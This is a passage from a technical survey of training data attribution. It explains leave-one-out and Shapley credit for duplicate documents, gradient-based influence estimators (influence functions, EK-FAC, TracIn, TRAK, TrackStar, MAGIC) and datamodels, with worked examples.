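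Actual training on the lookalike would lower the output. A readout that predicts the next word has separate weights for each word. A training step on a text changes the weights for "Vienna" by $\eta(y - p)\phi(x)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives "Vienna" in that text, and $y$ is 1 if "Vienna" comes next and 0 if it does not. The lookalike continues with "Graz", so $y$ is 0. If $p$ is 0.40, the step lowers the query's logit for "Vienna" by 0.01 × 0.40 × 24, or about 0.10. The artificial update used the same embeddings and step size but raised the output by 0.24, because it ignored which word comes next in the text.

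Actual training also changes the embeddings, and it mixes each step with many others that may repeat or undo its effect. The derivation is correct, but its counterfactual describes a training procedure that nobody uses. The derivation does identify information that similarity lacks, and restoring that information closed much of the gap to gradient-based methods in tests on corrupted training data.

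### Two identical documents

Leave-one-out retraining uses a realistic procedure, but it has difficulty with redundancy. Suppose two training documents are identical, and the probability of an output depends on them as follows:

| Copies in the training data | Probability of the output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 |
| One | 0.9 |
| Two | 0.9 |

Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Deleting both lowers the probability by 0.8. All these figures are correct, but someone who added up the individual effects would conclude that the pair has no influence.

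Starting from a dataset without the documents produces the opposite error. Adding either copy alone raises the probability by 0.8, so the sum is 1.6, twice the true joint effect. Heo and colleagues describe both errors for groups of similar examples, and note that the standard influence function scores a group by adding its members' scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also warns that additive scores over-count near-duplicates. To correct the sum, Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of examples. In all six combinations of dataset and model they tested, this brought the ranking of groups closer to the ranking obtained by retraining.

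### Neither, both or the pair

An influence score compares trained models. *GUDA* (2026), which traces generated images to groups of training images, explicitly distinguishes such comparisons from counterfactuals about individual causes. Which of the two copies caused the output is therefore a separate question, and work on causation offers three answers to it.

The first is that neither copy is a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes the "but-for" test used in law, under which one event causes another if the other would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the philosopher David Lewis's version for events that involve chance, under which an outcome depends on an event if its probability would have been much lower without the event. This version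 suits language models, but neither copy passes, because the probability stays at 0.9 when only that copy is removed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that the but-for test also finds no cause when a candidate wins an election 11–0, because no single vote made a difference. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about symmetrical cases like these, so he didn't use them to test a theory.

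*Causes and Explanations* (2013) supports counting both copies as causes. In its example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned everything down. Each match is a cause, because the fire would have depended on it if the other arsonist had done nothing.

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two copies together are a cause of the output, and each copy is only part of that cause. The definition allows someone testing for a cause to hold other facts as they actually were, but not to alter them, and removing one copy while the other remains doesn't change the output. If the output instead needed both documents, each would be a cause by itself. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation to be the right one, and suggests judging definitions by their usefulness.

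For training data, each answer corresponds to a different experiment. Deleting one of the two copies from the full dataset has an effect of 0, but the effect is 0.8 if the other copy is already missing or if both are deleted at once. Researchers can report any of these results without deciding what counts as a "cause", as long as they state which experiment they mean.

Training order complicates this. In an example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. People call her throw the cause, although Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway. Similarly, a model might learn a fact from the first of two copies it is trained on. The loss on the second copy would then already be low, so training on it would change little. Both copies would still have leave-one-out effects of 0, and only a method that follows the course of training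 could detect the difference between them.

### Dividing the credit

Another approach is to split the joint effect. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine adding the training examples in a random order and crediting each with the change it makes on arrival. The average over all orders is its Shapley value. A duplicate earns 0.8 when it arrives first and 0 when it arrives second, so each copy gets 0.4. In general,

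$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[V(S \cup \{k\}) - V(S)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $S$ runs over all sets of examples without $k$, and $V(S)$ is the behaviour of a model trained on $S$. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, explain that Shapley values have a property called efficiency: the shares add up to the effect of the whole dataset. The related Banzhaf value lacks this property. It is a plain average of the change over all the sets $S$.

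For two copies, the Banzhaf value is also 0.4. With ten copies, each gets a Shapley value of 0.08 but a Banzhaf value of only 0.0016, because a copy changes the result only when no other copy is present, and just one of the 512 possible sets of other copies is empty. Another measure, Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility*, is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the item. It is 1/2 for each of two copies and 1/10 for each of ten.

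Zhang and colleagues show how Shapley and Banzhaf values differ from leave-one-out effects, using a classifier that labels a point by a vote among its five nearest training points. For their chosen test points, only three training points had non-zero leave-one-out effects. After they duplicated every training point, all leave-one-out effects were zero, but most of the non-zero Shapley and Banzhaf values remained non-zero.

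Splitting credit has its own problems. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that copying an entire dataset transfers half of the total Shapley credit to the copies. In the two-document example, an owner who uploads a second copy of their document would raise their share from 0.40 to 0.53. Random data can also receive credit. When Zhang and colleagues added points with random labels, the original points lost over 25% of their total Shapley value, although their Banzhaf values did not change. A share also does not predict the effect of deleting a document, since no deletion in the two-document example changes the probability by 0.4.

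### Near-duplicates and memorisation

Exact copies with all-or-nothing effects are a simplification. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured influence in a real language model whose training data included near-duplicates. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique, and the rest were 100 records with four near-duplicates each, made by replacing one random token of the answer. The influence of one record on another was the average loss on the second record in models trained without the first, minus the average loss in models trained with it.

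They focused on *self-influence*, the effect of a record on the model's prediction of that same record, which researchers often use to measure memorisation. They also gave each question to a model trained on all the data and compared its answer with the training answer using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlapping word sequences.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
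| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap with the training answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of those without, yet the model reproduced them far more closely. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, it repeated whole phrases of the training answer, though it named the wrong inventor. A privacy check based on self-influence would have rated these records as safer, even though they were easier to extract.

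The near-duplicates were imperfect substitutes for one another. All four were missing from about one training set in 16, so if any one of them could fully replace the record, the record's self-influence should have fallen to about a sixteenth of 1.410, or 0.09. This measure is a Banzhaf value because it averages a record's effect over many training sets. A leave-one-out test on the complete data would always include every near-duplicate, so the effect of a single record would probably be even smaller.

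Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern among natural photographs. They trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and looked for pictures whose two largest influences were almost equal. In the closest case, a picture's influence on its own classification was 0.6680, and the influence of a near-duplicate was 0.6681.

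## Estimating influence from gradients

Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 models to measure influence among 1,500 short records, but nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document in its training data. Most influence methods therefore start from the finished model and use gradients to estimate what retraining would have done. The best known is the influence function, a technique from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) applied to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

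### From the weight of one example to the loss on the query

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $N$ training examples, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Koh and Liang upweight one example $z$ by a small $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$, and work out how far the minimum moves:

1. At the new minimum, $\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient of this sum is zero:

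$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \, \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

2. Write $\Delta$ for the shift $\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. The gradient of $R$ is zero at $\hat\theta$, so at a nearby point it is roughly $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. The gradient on $z$ hardly changes over such a short distance, so the condition becomes

$$H\Delta + \epsilon \, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$$

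3. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon \, H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

4. A small shift changes the query's loss by the dot product of the shift and the query's gradient:

$$\text{change in } L(q) \approx -\epsilon \, \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

5. Deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the query's loss changes by about $1/N$ times

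$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This last quantity is the usual influence score. It is positive if deleting the example would raise the query's loss, and such an example is called a proponent. The training gradient gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into how far the parameters move, which is less in directions where the losses on the other examples rise steeply. Koh and Liang describe this as the other examples' "resistance" to the change.

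The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the change in the training example's weight is small. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions, and the third is questionable when the example is deleted.

### A model that predicts the mean

The first two assumptions hold for the earlier one-parameter model, which learns the average of its data. Suppose the data are now 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model always predicts the same number, $\theta$. The loss on an example is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, so training sets $\theta$ to the mean, 4. The gradient on an example is $4 - z$ and the Hessian is 1. Deleting an example should therefore change the prediction by about $(4 - z)/4$.

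| Example | Distance from the prediction | Prediction without it | Actual change | Estimated change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 5.00 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 6 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

Every estimate has the right sign and is three-quarters of the actual change. In general the ratio is $(N-1)/N$ for this model, so with a million examples the error would be negligible. For small datasets, the estimate can be corrected by dividing it by one minus a measure of how strongly the example affects its own prediction. Here that measure is 1/4, and dividing by 3/4 gives the exact answers, turning 0.25 into 0.33 and −1.5 into −2. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this correction for logistic regression.

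A search for the training example nearest to the output, 4, would rank 3 first and 10 last. But deleting 3 has the smallest effect, and deleting 10 has six times as much. An example that the model already fits well has little influence on it. This model is an extreme case because it takes no input, so no example can be about the same subject as the query. In a language model, the gradients also depend on the texts, so resemblance is more likely to indicate influence.

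The errors grow if the behaviour is a loss. Suppose the correct answer to the query is 5, so that its loss is 0.5. The formula predicts that deleting 10 will raise the loss by 1.5, but the loss actually rises by 4, to 4.5. The estimate is too low because the formula underestimates the shift in the prediction and because step 4 treats a curved loss as a straight line.

### The Hessian is too big to invert

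The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with eight billion parameters, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and inverting it would take far more operations than that.

Koh and Liang show that leaving out the inverse Hessian can make harmful training examples look helpful. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a dot product of at least zero. Every training 7 therefore appears to help the model recognise a test 7 when the inverse Hessian is left out, but many of them turn out to be harmful when it is included.

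Fortunately, the score needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient $g$. A program can compute this vector once per query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. It can also multiply a vector by the Hessian on one training example, without writing the matrix down, for about the cost of one gradient. One of Koh and Liang's methods starts from $v_0 = g$ and repeats

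$$v_{j} = g + (I - H)\, v_{j-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $H$ were the single number 0.5 and $g$ were 1, the sequence would run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. In practice each step estimates $H$ from a randomly chosen example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that such methods can need thousands of steps.

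If the network has not converged, the loss may curve downwards along some directions, and there the formula moves the parameters the wrong way. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. Damping also limits the shift along nearly flat directions, so the choice of $\lambda$ affects the scores. For example, a curvature of 0.001 would multiply a pull by 1,000 without damping, but by only about 91 with $\lambda$ = 0.01.

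### What the estimate measures in a deep network

Koh and Liang tested a damped estimate on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. For the 100 training images with the largest scores, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by deleting each image and continuing training from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps. Retraining from scratch could have led to a quite different model.

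However, Grosse and colleagues cite a later paper, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021), as evidence that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks. One reason appears in step 2 of the derivation. If training stopped early, the gradient of $R$ is not zero, so re-optimising the model would finish the interrupted training as well as adjust for the missing example.

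The alternative target from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* is the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished model and changes the weight of one example, while penalising shifts in the parameters and in the outputs on the training data. It therefore describes a local adjustment to a particular model. Grosse and colleagues expect estimates of this kind to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

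*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) cites evidence that leave-one-out effects, which gradient methods try to estimate, depend heavily on chance in retraining, such as the order of the data. A single document's effect can easily be smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data. In that case, even a perfect estimate of the average effect would predict one retraining run badly.

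### Structured curvature: EK-FAC

Several methods replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, as *LoRIF* (2026) describes. This matrix combines the first derivatives of the model's outputs with the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. Park and colleagues note that it never has negative curvature. It is still as large as the Hessian, so it needs further simplification.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and so ignores curvature that links parameters in different layers. Within a layer, let $a$ be the vector of inputs and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights is the matrix $\delta a^\top$. K-FAC assumes that the products of the inputs and the products of the output gradients vary independently, which splits the layer's curvature into two small matrices:

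$$A = \text{average of } aa^\top, \qquad S = \text{average of } \delta\delta^\top$$

Multiplying a weight gradient $W$ by the inverse curvature then becomes $S^{-1} W A^{-1}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million.

EK-FAC keeps the main directions that this factorisation finds but measures the average squared gradient along each of them afresh. (The E stands for "eigenvalue-corrected".) The score is a sum over layers, which *Usable XAI* (2024) writes with damping as

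$$I(z, q) = \sum_{l} \nabla_l L(q)^\top \left(G_l + \lambda_l I\right)^{-1} \nabla_l L(z)$$

where $G_l$ is the approximate curvature of layer $l$.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application they knew of was a vision model with 300 million. Their estimates were about as accurate as those from the older iterative methods, and the inverse-Hessian step was orders of magnitude faster. However, they measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function and did not address how well that function captures real training.

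They still needed a gradient for every candidate document. They reduced this computation by processing dozens of queries together and by filtering the candidates with TF-IDF, a word-overlap score related to BM25, before computing any influence. Such a filter would probably discard the calendar, which shares only two words with the query about Ilse Varga, so its influence would never be computed. Even so, they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and considered only some of each model's parameters.

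### Following training through checkpoints: TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following the training run that actually happened. Suppose each training step uses one example. Their ideal measure adds up how much the query's loss fell in the steps that used example $z$:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[L(q, \theta_t) - L(q, \theta_{t+1})\right]$$

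The scores of all examples then sum to the total fall in the query's loss during training. Computing this would require knowing the query before training began, so TracIn approximates each fall by the step size times a dot product of gradients. In practice it uses only a few saved versions of the model, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_{t_i})$$

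On a small network that classified handwritten digits, the changes in loss that the gradient approximation predicted at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. The choice of checkpoint mattered more than the approximation error. Late in training the losses are flat and the gradients small, and scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did.

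TracIn handles duplicates better than leave-one-out retraining. If two copies of a document both lowered the query's loss when the model trained on them, both receive credit. But TracIn doesn't account for how later training changes the effect of an earlier step. Suppose a one-number model starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway to the example, which is 2 in the first step and 4 in the second. Its prediction rises to 1 and then to 2.5. Measured by changes in the prediction, TracIn assigns 1 to the first example and 1.5 to the second. Without the first example, the model would still have reached 2, so removing it lowers the final prediction by only 0.5, because the second step halved the first step's effect.

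*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) classes TracIn as a different kind of measure for the related reason that it holds the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time. The survey also calls it unrealistic to assume that each step uses one example and plain gradient descent. Pruthi and colleagues extend the formula to batches by giving each example its own term in the batch's average gradient. They say that the formula must be changed for other optimisers, which scale the gradient before each step.

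### Random projection and several models: TRAK

Even without a Hessian, the gradients take a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, one gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, and there is one for every training example. Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, compresses each gradient by *random projection*, which makes each number in the compressed vector a randomly weighted sum of all the original entries. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves dot products with high probability. A compressed vector of 4,096 numbers would take 8 kilobytes.

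TRAK has five steps:

1. Approximate the model by a linear one around its finished parameters. The behaviour is $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, and each example's gradient $\nabla f$ acts as its input to the linear model. This turns the network into a logistic regression, for which accurate influence formulas already exist.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix $P$ to get a short vector, $\phi(z) = P^\top \nabla f(z)$.
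3. Compute the score

$$\text{score}(z_i, q) = \phi(q)^\top \left(\Phi^\top \Phi\right)^{-1} \phi(z_i)\,(1 - p_i)$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the short vectors of all training examples. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian and is small enough to invert. The factor $1 - p_i$ shrinks the scores of examples that the model already predicts well.

4. Repeat for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and combine the results by averaging.
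5. Set scores close to zero to exactly zero, and move the rest towards zero by the same amount.

Training on random subsets in step 4 helps with duplicates, since some subsets contain only one of the copies. Averaging over models also reduces random variation from training. But the result describes what models trained this way tend to do, and a particular finished model may differ.

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, which fit a simple function to the outputs of many retrained models. TRAK predicted the effects of changing the training data about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. The comparison used image classifiers and a small text classifier, so it does not show that TRAK would be as accurate for a large generative model.

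### Optimiser correction and large gradients: TrackStar

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar for pretraining data. It combines several of these ideas and scores an example by

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P^\top\! \left(\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}\right), \qquad \text{score}(z, q) = \frac{G(z) \cdot G(q)}{\|G(z)\|\,\|G(q)\|}$$

The division by $\sqrt{V}$ is the optimiser correction. Most language models are trained with an optimiser that keeps a running average, $V$, of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$. A parameter whose gradients are usually around 10 therefore needs a much larger gradient to move as far as one whose gradients are usually around 0.1. Suppose an example's gradient is 5 for the first parameter and 0.2 for the second. After the division the values are 0.5 and 2, so the example mainly affects the second parameter, even though its raw gradient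 is larger for the first.

$P$ is a random projection, as in TRAK. The matrix $R$ stands in for the Hessian and is computed from the projected gradients of both training examples and queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of gradient directions that all the queries share, for instance because they follow the same template. Each vector is multiplied by $R^{-1/2}$, so their dot product contains $R^{-1}$.

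The last operation, *unit normalisation*, divides each vector by its length, which turns the score into a cosine similarity. This addresses a common criticism of gradient methods. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outlying training examples can have very large gradients, which leads TracIn to overestimate their influence. Such examples can appear near the top of the rankings for many unrelated queries. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, divides EK-FAC scores by the length of the training gradient for the same reason. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which traces harmful replies to training examples, omits the Hessian and takes the cosine of gradients at the last checkpoint.

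A normalised score compares the directions of two gradients, so it no longer estimates how large a change deleting an example would cause. In the model that predicts the mean, the outlier 10 has the largest gradient and also the largest effect. Dividing each gradient by its length would leave only its sign, so 1, 2 and 3 would get the same score, and 10 would get a score of equal size with the opposite sign.

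Normalisation can also favour short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts with normalised scores, 22% of the sentences in the top ten had no finite verb. A typical one was "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to normalisation, because a single mention of a name accounts for much of a short text's gradient.

Sindlinger and colleagues also compared ways of approximating curvature. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether each method ranked those sentences highly. All the methods used compressed, normalised gradients. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Plain gradient similarity, which doesn't correct for curvature, was consistently the weakest. They used only one random seed, but the result agrees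 with a 2025 paper they cite by Hong and colleagues, in which K-FAC and EK-FAC had lower approximation error than leaving curvature out. Better inverse-Hessian products seem to improve the scores, though Sindlinger and colleagues also cite fine-tuning experiments in which EK-FAC often did no better than using no curvature.

### Sampling nearby models: Bayesian influence functions

Another way round the Hessian is to look at many slightly different models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples parameter settings around the finished model and records two numbers for each: the loss on the training example and the behaviour on the query. The influence is the negative covariance of these two numbers, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) writes as

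$$\text{BIF}(z, \phi) = -\,\text{Cov}_{\theta}\left[L(z, \theta),\ \phi(\theta)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the behaviour and $\theta$ varies over a probability distribution that favours settings with low training loss. If the behaviour tends to be high wherever the loss on the example is low, giving that example more weight should raise the behaviour.

The covariance can replace the Hessian because the parameter varies less when the loss curves more sharply, so its variance already contains the inverse curvature. In the model that predicts the mean, if the distribution comes from the sum of the four losses, the parameter varies around 4 with a variance of 1/4. The covariance then predicts that deleting 3 will change the prediction by +0.25 and deleting 10 will change it by −1.5, the same values the influence function gives.

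Nobody can sample the whole distribution for a large network, so the method instead takes noisy gradient steps with a pull back towards the trained parameters. The user must choose the strength of that pull, much as with damping, and the pull again restricts the answer to the neighbourhood of one model. The method also replaces one difficult matrix calculation with evaluating each training example once for every sampled set of parameters.

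### Differentiating through training: MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the influence function exactly, by differentiating through the whole training run. They give each training example a weight, normally 1, and treat the finished model's output on the query as a function $f$ of all the weights $w$. The prediction for a different dataset is then

$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla_w f(\mathbf{1}) \cdot (w - \mathbf{1})$$

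where $\mathbf{1}$ stands for the original weights and a deleted example has weight 0. To find the gradient, the algorithm starts from the finished model and works backwards through the training steps. At each step it records how the weights of that batch affected the result, and then how the parameters before the step did.

The two-step model that trained on 2 and then on 4 illustrates the procedure. At the second step, the prediction rises by 1.5 per unit of weight on the 4. This step also halves any earlier change in the parameter. At the first step, the parameter rises by 1 per unit of weight on the 2, so the final prediction rises by 0.5. The scores are 0.5 for the 2 and 1.5 for the 4, which are exactly the amounts the prediction falls when each example is deleted alone. Adding the scores gives an estimated fall of 2 for deleting both examples, but the actual fall is 2.5.

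Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining, and comparing predicted with actual losses. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they deleted more of the data, up to 20%, as expected from the two-step example.

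Part of MAGIC's advantage comes from being tested on one particular training run. The experiments fixed the data order and every other source of chance, so MAGIC differentiated the same run that was then repeated with fewer examples. TRAK averages over models and is not designed to predict a particular run. Even so, the result shows that a linear estimate can predict the effect of small deletions in a deep network very well. Much of the earlier failure for which influence functions were criticized must therefore come from how methods approximated the influence function or from the randomness of retraining.

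MAGIC needs a training procedure in which a small change in a training example's weight has a smooth effect, and many standard procedures lack this property. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes obtain it by starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but they then cannot trace data from those steps. Each query also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on a small classifier took only 15 minutes, but a thousand queries on a large model would be prohibitive.

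In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce that computation by sharing backward passes among queries. One pass can handle a weighted combination of queries, and their algorithm, SPELL, chooses combinations from which it can estimate the individual scores. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages from children's stories and traced 500 queries, again testing with random 1% deletions.

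| Backward passes for 500 queries | Rank correlation with retraining |
| --- | --- |
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other practical methods at the same number of passes. Random combinations, for example, reached 0.32 with 50 passes. But using a tenth as many passes still loses most of MAGIC's accuracy, and SPELL needs an extra forward calculation for each backward pass.

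### Reweighting and rewriting in large language models

Developers often want influence scores so that they can change a model's behaviour by changing its data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which deleting or upweighting a language model's high-scoring training examples had little advantage over doing the same to random ones. Either the scores pick the wrong examples, or changing an example's weight is a poor way to use it. Luo and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

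They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four open models of one to seven billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score each fine-tuning example by its estimated effect on the probability of abstaining responses to 300 questions. They selected sets from the top and bottom of the ranking, each 2.5% of the data, and random sets of the same size. Then they retrained from the same starting model, with the data in the same order, after either deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses while keeping the instructions.

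Deleting or doubling examples had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made the models abstain more often, and rewriting them as answers had the reverse effect. Both effects were much larger than those Luo and colleagues got by rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the largest of the four models. On the safety test HarmBench, where the unmodified model scored 0.841 and higher is safer, the results were:

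| Change to the selected examples | Highest influence scores | Lowest influence scores | Random examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples slightly lowered the model's safety score, while doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful ones raised it. Rewriting the helpful examples lowered the score far more than rewriting random ones, but on another set of harmful prompts the scores were close, at 0.334 for the helpful examples and 0.346 for random ones.

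The rewriting result suggests that the ranking finds places in the data where different training would alter the behaviour, but it does not show that the influence function predicts the effect of reweighting. The score describes a change in an example's weight. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, rewriting is not a larger version of that change, because a new response produces a new gradient. The failure under reweighting may come from the EK-FAC approximation, given how well MAGIC predicted random deletions in Gemma-2B. Redundancy could also contribute, if the model can still learn the same behaviour from other examples after the selected ones are gone.

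Luo and colleagues also compared selecting examples by influence with selecting them by the model's internal representations. They found a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to unanswerable questions and chose the examples furthest along it. Rewriting these examples to discourage abstention worked about as well as rewriting the ones chosen by influence. Rewriting them to encourage abstention worked much less well, probably because many already contained abstentions, which left little to change.

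## Estimating influence by retraining and by unlearning

Researchers can estimate each training example's influence from the outputs of models trained on many different subsets of the data, rather than from gradients. Training these models takes so much computation that researchers have looked for substitutes, such as training smaller models or making a trained model forget some of its data.

### Datamodels

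Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed the retraining approach for image classifiers. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a model's output on one query from a list of which training examples were present. It uses no information about what the examples contain. Building one takes five steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing the same share of the examples, such as half.
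2. Train a new model on each subset.
3. Record each model's output on the query. Ilyas and colleagues use the hard margin, the correct answer's lead in logits.
4. Write each subset as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every example that is present.
5. Find a weight for each example, so that a constant plus the weights of the examples present comes as close as possible to the recorded output.

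With $m$ subsets $S_i$ and outputs $f_i$, the last step chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(w_0 + \sum_{j \in S_i} w_j - f_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The final term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that most examples hardly affect any given query. A datamodel fitted to 300,000 trained models without this penalty predicted new outputs worse than one fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

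Suppose the training data consist of two identical documents and an unrelated one. As before, the probability of the output is 0.1 without either copy and 0.9 with at least one. Three documents have only eight subsets, so it is possible to train on all of them:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Unrelated document | Actual probability | Datamodel's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
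| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

When every subset appears once and there is no penalty, the best weight for a document is the average output with it minus the average output without it. Copy 1 gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and copy 2 also gets 0.4. The unrelated document gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and the constant is 0.3.

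The datamodel correctly predicts that deleting both copies lowers the probability by 0.8. It wrongly predicts that deleting one copy lowers it by 0.4, when doing so has no effect. No set of weights could get both right, because a sum of weights cannot represent the fact that either copy is enough on its own. The prediction of 1.1 is also impossible for a probability, though a margin can exceed 1.

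### Subset size and Shapley values

The datamodel weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 are also the documents' Shapley values. With ten copies, however, the two differ. If each copy enters a subset with probability $p$, the other nine are all absent with probability $(1-p)^9$, so a copy's weight is $0.8(1-p)^9$. This weight is 0.0016 when subsets contain half the data, which is the Banzhaf value, and 0.31 when they contain a tenth. The Shapley value, 0.08, is the average of the weight over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, so it combines subsets of every size, while a datamodel describes an example's effect in training sets of about one size.

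Ilyas and colleagues observed this dependence on subset size in real data. For one test photograph, a datamodel based on 10% subsets gave its largest weights to a group of near-duplicates that the 50% datamodel missed. For other photographs, the 50% datamodel found similar images that the 10% one missed.

### Accuracy and cost

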